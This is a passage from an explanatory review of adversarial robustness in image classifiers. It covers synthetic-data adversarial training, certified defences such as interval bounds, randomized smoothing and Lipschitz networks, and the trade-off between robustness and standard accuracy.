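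In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model and varied the number of synthetic images while keeping the amount of training fixed. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Synthetic images | At the best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
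| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting disappeared with half a million synthetic images. Adding more images helped little because the network was too small to use them in the training time allowed. A larger network, trained for longer on 50 million images, reached 70.69% robust accuracy.

These images help even though the diffusion model had seen only the CIFAR-10 training set. Wang and colleagues found that image quality matters. When they generated each image in five steps instead of 20, the images were much less like real ones, and robust accuracy dropped from 63.4% to 57.8%. But Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, point to evidence that synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that this may matter more than how realistic they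 look.

Huang, Chen and Lin also used the diffusion model to guide the classifier. During training, they rewarded the classifier for matching its representation of an adversarial image to the diffusion model's internal representation of the original. With a vision transformer and 50 million synthetic images, this raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.31% to 72.03%. For one ImageNet network, at a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 54.34% to 56.42%. These gains are modest, but standard accuracy rose too. Sparse autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of the ImageNet networks trained this way with smaller errors, which fits Gorton and Lewis's finding that more robust networks show less sign of superposition.

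Human accuracy is probably a better target on CIFAR-10 than a perfect score. In a small study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people correctly classify about 90% of the images AutoAttack produces, because about 10% no longer fit their original label. The best of these models scores about 18 points lower.

### Changes that the training did not cover

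Adversarial training protects best against the kind of change used in training. Wang and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, each with 50 million synthetic images, one against L-infinity attacks and the other against L2 attacks. Under L2 attacks with a budget of about 0.5, the L2-trained network was 84.86% accurate. Huang and colleagues list 69.78% for the L-infinity-trained one, about 15 points lower. An attacker with this L2 budget can change a single pixel value by 128 steps out of 255, 16 times the limit used in the L-infinity training.

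More concentrated attacks do more damage. For example, Scionis and colleagues' model, which was trained against L-infinity attacks, collapsed under L1 attacks. Larger changes also cause problems, even when they are measured in the norm used for training. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier did well against changes up to its training budget of 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that.

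### From failed attacks to proofs

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of an attack missing an error. They ran 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points on an image of an "8", with a budget of 0.1. The network still classified the worst image they found as an "8". An exhaustive search then found a change within that budget that made the network classify the image as a "2".

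A certificate proves that no change within a specified set will alter the model's prediction. Exact methods determine whether such a change exists, but the computation grows so quickly with the size of the network that, as of 2019, none had handled more than about 100,000 units. Conservative methods scale better because they compute only a safe bound on the effect of the changes. If the bound is not tight enough to certify a prediction, the prediction may or may not be robust.

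### Interval bounds on one small layer

Interval bound propagation is a conservative method that sends a range of values through the network in place of a single value. Each range has a centre μ and a radius *r*. A layer that multiplies its inputs by weights *W* and adds constants *b* changes them as follows:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = W\mu + b \qquad\qquad r_{\text{new}} = |W|\,r$$

Here |*W*| is the table of weights with every minus sign removed. The radii always add together, because in the worst case every input moves in the most harmful direction. A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

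Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4, and an attacker who can move each by 0.1. Its first layer computes

$$h_1 = x_1 - x_2 \qquad\qquad h_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 0.9$$

Both radii are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives these ranges:

| Unit | Centre | Radius | Range | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| *h*₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |

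The network then computes the score *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.35 from the values after the ReLU, and outputs "cat" if the score is positive. The original input scores 0.45. The lowest score the ranges allow is 0 − 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.05, which is still positive. This proves that no permitted change can turn the output into "dog".

The bound is more pessimistic than necessary because it combines *h*₁ = 0, which requires *x*₁ = 0.5, with *h*₂ = 0.3, which requires *x*₁ = 0.7. The lowest score an attacker can reach is 0.25. If the final constant were 0.2 instead of 0.35, the true minimum would be 0.1 and every attack would fail, but the bound would be −0.1, so the method would give no certificate.

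In a deep network this overestimation builds up from layer to layer, and with ordinary training the ranges often become too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues included the bounds in training to avoid this. They added a second loss, computed from the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible scores for the others, and raised the budget gradually from zero. With this training, the network's bounds became tight. Computing them takes only about as much computation as running the network twice.

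This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from the previous best of 21.8% to 32.0%. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it reached only 6.1%, even at 1/255. Research on L-infinity certificates still mostly uses small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows recent practice in testing on a seven-layer network, using digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

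### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier *f* and build a new classifier *g* from it. To classify an image, *g* adds random noise to many copies of it and returns the label that *f* gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

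The noise η is drawn from a normal distribution, and σ is the typical size of the noise added to each number. Let *p*_A be a lower bound on the probability of the most common label and *p*_B an upper bound on the probability of any other. Then *g* gives the same label for every change with an L2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

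Suppose σ is 0.5 and *f* labels at least 90% of the noisy copies "cat". All other labels together then account for at most 10%, so *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the image hardly changes its cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, and *f* has to treat a noisy copy in the same way whichever cloud it came from. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the classifier that would lose the most "cat" answers when the cloud moves. It has a flat border at right angles to the move, and its probability of answering "cat" falls from *p*_A to

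$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, a change of size 0.5 can lower the share of "cat" answers from 90% to as little as 61%, and a change of size 0.64 can lower it to as little as 50%, where "cat" may lose its majority. These limits hold for any *f*, including a network of any size, because the proof assumes nothing about how *f* works.

Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

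1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound *p*_A from the count, with at most a 0.1% chance that the true probability is lower.
4. If *p*_A is above 0.5, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). Otherwise, return no answer.

Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds on one graphics card. Predicting a label without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but on 12% of images the votes were too close to give an answer. An attacker could exploit this by pushing images towards a tie. The number of copies also limits the certified radius, which can't exceed about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

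*g* is accurate only if *f* can recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained *f* on such images. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. Their best certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

Later methods first clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, so that *f* can be an ordinary pretrained classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the diffusion model misestimates the noise, so the cleaned images differ from those *f* was trained on. They searched for the noise that made this mismatch most harmful and trained *f* on the resulting images. This form of adversarial training improved certified accuracy on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

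### Limiting how fast the score can change

A third kind of certificate uses the Lipschitz constant *K*, which limits how quickly a classifier's score can change. If an image changes by an L2 distance *d*, its score changes by at most *Kd*. If a score of 0 separates two classes, an image with score *s* therefore keeps its label under any change smaller than |*s*|/*K*.

Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a safe value for *K*, but usually one that is much too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, so an image with a score of 2 would get a radius of only about 0.002. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building the network from orthogonal matrices, which can rotate or reflect a vector but never change its length. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, so the product is also 1 however many layers there are. The attention mechanism in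 transformers has no simple limit of this kind, so *LipNeXt* replaces it with a step that shifts information between neighbouring parts of the image.

Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters. Hu and colleagues trained versions with 1 to 2 billion and found that certified accuracy kept improving with size. On ImageNet, at a radius of 1, they improved on earlier Lipschitz methods by up to 8%. Their guarantee is certain and needs no sampling, unlike that of randomized smoothing.

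### Certified accuracy in 2026

Results for large images have improved a lot since 2018, but certificates still cover only fairly small changes. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports these figures for its method.

| Dataset | Standard accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 0.75 | 44.3% |
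| ImageNet | 72.3% | 1.5 | 32.7% |

An L2 change of 1.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each pixel value by about one step out of 255. The usual L-infinity attack on ImageNet can move every value by four steps, for a total L2 size of about 6.1. The certificate behind the 32.7% covers every change in its region, but that region is smaller, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 56.42% that Huang and colleagues measured under AutoAttack.

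According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), methods that use diffusion models still have the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet, but the paper's method is 9 to 12 times faster.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate applies only to one norm and one radius. Randomized smoothing works well for L2 but poorly for L-infinity. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proved that if a method uses only how often each label comes up under noise, the largest L-infinity change it can usefully certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of values in the input. For a 224 by 224 colour image, 1/√*d* is about two-thirds of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale. The theorem does not specify the constant factor, so the actual limit may be a multiple of this figure.

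Visible patches need their own certificates. *CertMask* (2025) considers square patches that cover 1% to 3% of an ImageNet picture, where the attacker can change the pixels freely. Even a 1% patch contains about 1,500 pixel values, and changing them all from black to white is an L2 change of about 39, far larger than any L2 certificate covers. However, a patch certificate gives no protection against a faint change to the whole image.

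A certificate also doesn't prove that the label is right. If a model labels a dog as a cat, a certificate proves only that small changes to the image won't change that label. Certified accuracy counts a test image only if the model's label is correct, but in use nobody knows the correct label. If new images come from a different camera or hospital, their certificates remain mathematically valid, but the share of correct labels may fall.

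### Do robust models see as people do?

Robust accuracy and certificates both concern small regions around particular images. Adversarial training does not directly constrain where a model places the borders between classes outside those regions. It could still lead the model to use the same visual features as people, and several earlier studies suggested that it does.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, review studies in which researchers designed images to change the outputs or internal activity of adversarially trained networks. These images also influenced people's judgments and the activity of monkeys' visual brain areas. In a 2020 experiment, Golan and colleagues generated images that a robust and an ordinary model labelled differently, and people tended to agree with the robust model. But when both models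 were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images.

Reznik and colleagues designed a harder test, using recognisable images on which robust models disagree. They took four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained at 4/255, and for each possible pair chose two classes, such as "lion" and "race car". An automated search then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one classifier was confident of the first class and the other of the second. The generator was trained on ImageNet, so its images contained object-like forms, though some were ambiguous.

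They made 1,008 images in eight classes and showed them to 60 people. Each person chose between the two labels for 168 images, so every image got ten human judgments. Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images built to expose it. The majority judgment of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the four classifiers' average agreement with them was between 45.3% and 54.5%.

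The two classifiers in a pair always gave opposite answers, so every human choice matched exactly one of them, and the four classifiers' scores had to average about 50%. The experiment tested whether any of the four would score much higher than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who shared one classifier's borders, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the four real classifiers came near this with real people, so none draws its borders where people do. A score that also took confidence into account showed a weak match with people for the two convolutional networks, but no clear match for the two transformers.

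Scores on images built to expose other classifiers are a better measure of general agreement, because the design did not fix them. On these images, the four classifiers matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, well above chance. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 further models from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. On average, these models agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for two people.

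The earlier evidence and the new results are compatible, because adversarial training can make a model more like people than ordinary training does and still leave a large gap. Among the 17 models, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust ones agreed with people more. But all the models were built for L-infinity changes of 4/255, and the images were deliberately extreme cases, so the scores don't measure how often robust models and people disagree about ordinary photographs.

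## Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarially trained image classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary classifiers do. This may be because no classifier could be both highly accurate and robust on the same task, or because current training methods fall short of what is possible. Whether the lost accuracy matters in practice depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do.

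### A task where no classifier can have both

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which the conflict is provable. The label *y* is 1 or −1, each half of the time. Every input has one strong feature, *x*₁, and *d* weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

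Each weak feature is a random number from a normal distribution whose mean lies slightly on the label's side of zero.

With *p* = 0.95, 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of the strong feature gives the right label 95% of the time, and the sign of any one weak feature only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features varies much less than any one of them. Its standard deviation is 0.01 and its mean is 0.03 on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

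An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of every weak feature to the wrong side of zero. Their average then gives the wrong label 99.87% of the time. The attacker can't reverse the sign of the strong feature, because that takes a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only the weak features therefore has almost perfect standard accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both.

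Tsipras and colleagues proved that no other classifier escapes this conflict. If a classifier errs on at most a share δ of ordinary inputs, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof relies on mixed inputs, in which the strong feature points to one label and the weak features lean towards the other. A share 1 − *p* of ordinary inputs are mixed, and in these the weak features indicate the correct label, whereas under attack a share *p* are mixed and the strong feature is correct. The attack exactly reproduces the distribution of ordinary mixed inputs, so the classifier can't distinguish the two kinds. Following the weak features more often therefore makes it more accurate on ordinary mixed inputs and less accurate under attack.

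Suppose *p* = 0.95 and a classifier errs on 1% of ordinary inputs. Mixed inputs make up 5% of ordinary inputs, so the classifier follows the strong feature on only a fifth of them, even if all its errors are on mixed inputs. Under attack, 95% of inputs are mixed, and the classifier gets a fifth of those right, which is 19% of all inputs. It gets the other 5% wrong because every feature now points to the wrong label. A classifier that errs on 4% of ordinary inputs can reach a robust accuracy of 76%, and one that errs on 5% can reach 95%.

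More training data would not help, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. The bound disappears if the strong feature always matches the label. A game like Go is closer to that case, because its rules determine which moves win.

Tsipras and colleagues also measured the cost on CIFAR-10 by training the same network against attacks of different sizes.

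| L-infinity budget in training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.20% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Without adversarial training, robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was zero. Mixing ordinary images into adversarial training at that budget recovered about five points of standard accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by about four. On handwritten digits at a budget of 0.1, adversarial training did not reduce standard accuracy, which was 99.36% with it and 99.31% without it. When training images were scarce, adversarial training raised standard accuracy on digits, much as adding varied copies of the images would.

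The CIFAR-10 results match what we would expect from the constructed task. But they don't show that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable for photographs, because a less effective training method would produce the same pattern.

### Standard error and boundary error

TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that Rice and colleagues matched with early stopping, treats the balance between the two accuracies as something to adjust. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it from a simple identity:

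$$\text{robust error} \;=\; \text{standard error} \;+\; \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly but an attacker can push across a border between classes. For the earlier model with 94% standard and 75% robust accuracy, the boundary error is 19%.

Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which reducing standard error increases boundary error. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the labels alternate in stripes as wide as the largest change the attacker can make. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no standard error, but the attacker can move any input across a border, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a standard error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%.

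Unusually, the true label in this example changes when the attacker moves a number into the next stripe. The perfect classifier labels the moved number correctly, but robust error counts this as a mistake because it still treats the original label as the right answer.

TRADES gives each part of the error its own term in the training loss. In its usual form, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

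The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second term, *D* measures how much an attacker can change the model's output, whether or not that output was right. Minimizing it therefore pushes the borders away from the training images. A larger β puts more weight on robustness. Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, and in the striped example a very large β leads to the classifier that always gives the same answer.

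### Are the classes in real photographs too close together?

In the striped example and in Tsipras and colleagues' task, the classes touch or overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this is true of image datasets by measuring the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest training image of a different class.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes |
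|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

These figures leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 in SVHN. In every dataset, the distance between classes is at least three times the distance the attacker can move an image.

Yang and colleagues then proved that if images of different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, there is a classifier that labels every image correctly, even after an attacker moves it by less than *r*. This classifier gives each input the label of the class nearest to it. An image moved by less than *r* is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other, so its label stays the same. For CIFAR-10, *r* would be 0.106, more than three times the change attackers are usually allowed. They conclude that the trade-off is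 "not intrinsic" to image classification.

The proof requires the distance to every possible image of a class, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs must be rare if none turn up in the test sets. This argument is weak in high dimensions. If we drew 50,000 inputs from Tsipras and colleagues' task with its 10,000 weak features, even the closest pair from different classes would typically be more than 4 apart, about 70 times the attacker's budget of 0.06, because two random inputs nearly always differ a lot in at least one of those features. The sample would pass the separation test, but the bound would still hold.

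*On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (2023) agrees with Yang and colleagues that conflicts like the one in the constructed task do not cause the trade-off seen in practice, but it does not accept that a neural network able to represent the true border must exist. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that inputs whose correct label is uncertain limit certified robust accuracy. For real photographs, nobody has proved either that the conflict is unavoidable or that it is absent.

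### A shortage of data

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, it may be hard to learn. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which one training example is enough for 99% standard accuracy, but robust accuracy requires many more.

Each input is a list of *d* numbers, and the two classes are clouds of points around opposite centres, θ and −θ. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and the noise in each number is about *d*^(1/4), or 10 if *d* is 10,000. A linear classifier can use the average of the training examples as its weights, with the signs reversed for examples from the second class. Even one example is enough to make the classifier accurate, because the signal adds up across the 10,000 numbers while the noise largely cancels.

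An attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights, as in the linear argument. With one example the weights are mostly noise, each about *d*^(1/4) in size, so the attacker can lower the score by about ε*d* · *d*^(1/4). The score itself is only about *d*. Averaging *n* examples divides the noise in the weights by √*n*, and the attack stops working once

$$\epsilon\,\frac{d^{1/4}}{\sqrt{n}} \;<\; 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \;>\; \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

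up to a constant factor. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method of any kind can do much better. If the number of dimensions is a hundred times as large, robust learning needs about ten times as many examples, while standard learning still needs only one.

The number of examples needed for robustness depends on the type of data. If every number in an input is 1 or −1, a classifier can first round off small changes, and it then needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, which may explain why they have been so much easier to defend than photographs.

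In this account, robustness requires more training examples, and a classifier with enough of them can be accurate both with and without an attack. Yang and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account well. Their adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, and about 93% of them under a PGD attack. On test images the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was both accurate and robust on the images it had trained on, but much less so on new ones.

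Methods that help a network generalise should then improve both standard and robust accuracy, and some do. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES. On SVHN, standard accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and dropout slightly lowered the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training.

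More data had a larger effect. *RobustBench* lists two versions of the WideResNet-70-16 network that show this. One from 2020, trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, has a standard accuracy of 85.29% and a robust accuracy of 57.14%. The version that Wang and colleagues trained in 2023 with 50 million synthetic images has a standard accuracy of 93.25% and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. Other details of the training also changed, so the extra images may not account for the whole gain. But standard and robust accuracy could not have risen together, by about 8 and 13.5 points, if robustness could be gained only by losing accuracy.

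### What should a robust model predict?

Part of the conflict may come from the way researchers define the training loss. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, start from the fact that a classifier outputs probabilities. Suppose that the true probability of "cat" is 90% for one image and 70% for a slightly altered, blurrier version. The best possible model would output exactly those numbers. The usual robust loss penalises it for the 70%, because it compares the output for the altered image with the truth about the original:

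$$\text{usual loss: } \max_{x'} D\big(P(y\mid x),\,f(x')\big) \qquad\quad \text{SCORE: } \max_{x'} D\big(P(y\mid x'),\,f(x')\big)$$

Here *x*′ is any permitted altered version of *x*. Under the usual loss, even the true probabilities do not get the best score, and training favours a model whose outputs vary too little. SCORE (self-consistent robust error) compares the model's output for each image with the true probabilities for that same image, so the true probabilities get a perfect score.

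Nobody knows the true probabilities for an altered photograph, so Pang and colleagues could not minimise SCORE directly. They proved that the usual loss gives an upper bound on SCORE when *D* behaves like a distance. The standard choice of *D* does not, so in practice they used squared error. For a WideResNet-70-16 trained with a million synthetic images, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.94% to 88.57%, while robust accuracy barely changed, from 63.58% to 63.74%.

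They also varied β in TRADES on a smaller network. Lowering it from 6 to 2 raised standard accuracy from 86.64% to 89.28% and reduced robust accuracy from 60.78% to 60.13%, a gain of about four points of standard accuracy for each point of robust accuracy lost.

The new definition removes a conflict from the training loss, but it doesn't account for the measured drop in accuracy. Robust accuracy depends only on the model's final label, so both definitions give the same score as long as no permitted change alters the correct label. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains when data are limited.

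### Ignoring changes that matter

If the perturbation budget is large enough, some permitted changes alter what an image shows and therefore its correct label. A model that keeps its original answer then counts as robust but is wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls these changed inputs invariance-based adversarial examples.

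They tested this on handwritten digits with an L-infinity budget of 0.4, which lets an attacker turn black into dark grey and white into light grey. For each of 100 digits, a program searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the original as far towards it as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled samples of the altered images. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

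One tested model was certified to have 87% robust accuracy at this budget. On the program's images, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps its answer for many images that people would label differently.

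More robust models were more likely to miss changes that altered the label people gave an input. When changes of up to 0.3 had altered people's label, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained against changes of that size never did. Even networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST contains only clean, centred digits. A model can therefore rely on patterns that are very hard to change but have little to do with a digit's shape. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an "8" in MNIST. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not solve it.

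Robustness can conflict with accuracy because pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch with two altered copies, one with a pineapple in place of the bird and one with faint random noise. Both changes have the same L2 size. A model that labels the original correctly and keeps that label under every change of this size will mislabel the pineapple. If it labels the pineapple correctly, the noise might also change its label. The researchers also proved that finding a distance that always matches human judgement is as hard as solving the classification task.

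For CIFAR-10 photographs, they cite work in which L-infinity changes of 25/255, about three times the usual budget of 8/255, reliably fooled people. The problem may already start at 8/255, where some of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their original labels. A model that scored 100% against those labels would probably be ignoring some changes that matter.

### What present methods cost

*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, compares the standard accuracy of 186 defended models from *RobustBench* with published figures for ordinary models. Its most useful comparison is with an ordinary model of the same design. No published figure existed for that comparison for 94 of the defended models, so it used a related design as a proxy. The last column of the table excludes these 94 models.

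| Setting | Models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to matched ordinary model | Mean gap without proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

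CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, with only 500 training images in each. The larger gap there fits the argument about data, although having more classes also makes the task harder in other ways.

Some of the proxies are poor. On CIFAR-10, *VanillaBench* uses a smaller relative's accuracy, 95.34%, for the large WideResNet-70-16. That is lower than the 96.0% it lists for WideResNet-28-10, which is also smaller. This probably makes the accuracy lost to robustness look slightly smaller than it is.

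The CIFAR-100 figure has a worse problem, since it seems to use the CIFAR-10 baseline by mistake. *VanillaBench* gives the leading CIFAR-100 model a standard accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its baseline, so the baseline must be 95.34%. That is the CIFAR-10 figure, whereas the matched accuracy for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 is only 80.75%. The average gap of 17.5 points is almost certainly too large, and 14.0 is the safer estimate, although it rests on only ten models.

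Even the direct matches compare published numbers rather than results from controlled experiments. About a quarter of the defended CIFAR-10 models had extra training data, and the ordinary ImageNet models used an older training recipe. Both differences make the loss of accuracy look smaller. Two defended models were more accurate than their matched baselines by about 0.4 points each, but such mismatches could easily produce differences this small.

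The loss of accuracy has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, defended models from 2019 averaged 62.6% standard accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. *VanillaBench* lists a version of WideResNet-94-16 with an added component called MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model under L-infinity attacks of 8/255. Its standard accuracy is 93.6% and its robust accuracy is 75.28%.

That robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack alone. According to *RobustBench*, a further attack designed to get around the MeanSparse component lowered it to 73.10%, below the leaderboard's 73.71% for the same network without the component. So MeanSparse had apparently made AutoAttack less effective without making the model more robust. The network without MeanSparse ranked first in April 2026, with a standard accuracy of 93.68%. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, a further attack likewise lowered the MeanSparse model's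 robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, just behind a model with 42.66%.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same network as first on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 list had no entries after 2024, so it may not include the best current models.

Combining a robust network with an ordinary one reduces the loss of standard accuracy further. One *RobustBench* entry that mixes the outputs of two such networks reaches 95.19% standard accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy is about two points higher than that of Wang and colleagues' network, and its robust accuracy is one point lower. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% standard accuracy, which is still more than four points higher.

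### When the cost matters in use

Most inputs to a working system are ordinary. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which mostly encounters regular street signs and rarely an adversarial one. They warn that if robustness reduces accuracy on regular signs, the designer may decide to leave the robustness out.

A rough calculation shows how rare attacks must be for that to make sense. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 96% of unaltered images and never right under attack, while a robust one scores 93.68% and 73.71%. If a share *q* of all inputs are attacks, both make the same number of errors when

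$$(1-q)\times(96 - 93.68) \;=\; q\times 73.71$$

which gives a *q* of about 3%. With fewer attacks than that, the ordinary classifier makes fewer mistakes. For the average defended ImageNet model in *VanillaBench*, which is 8.5 points less accurate and has a robust accuracy of 46.7%, the break-even share is about 15%.

This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but an attacker will usually choose the errors that do the most harm. If an error under attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, the CIFAR-10 break-even share falls from 3% to about 0.03%. The ordinary model would probably be better for a photo-sorting app, but there is good reason to accept the robust model's lower accuracy in a malware filter, because attackers adapt to it.

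Average accuracy can also hide which classes a model has become worse at recognising. Yang and colleagues point out that if one class makes up a tiny part of the test set, the model's accuracy on that class could fall sharply and the overall figure would hardly change.

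## What happens when inputs change without an attacker?

Inputs can change without anyone planning it, for example when a classifier encounters a new camera, an unusual background or a different group of users. When researchers tested image classifiers on natural changes, adversarial training mostly did not protect them. This makes it harder to accept that adversarial training usually reduces a classifier's accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

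### A shortcut that fails on a new background

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses a cow on a beach, because it has learned to rely on the grass.

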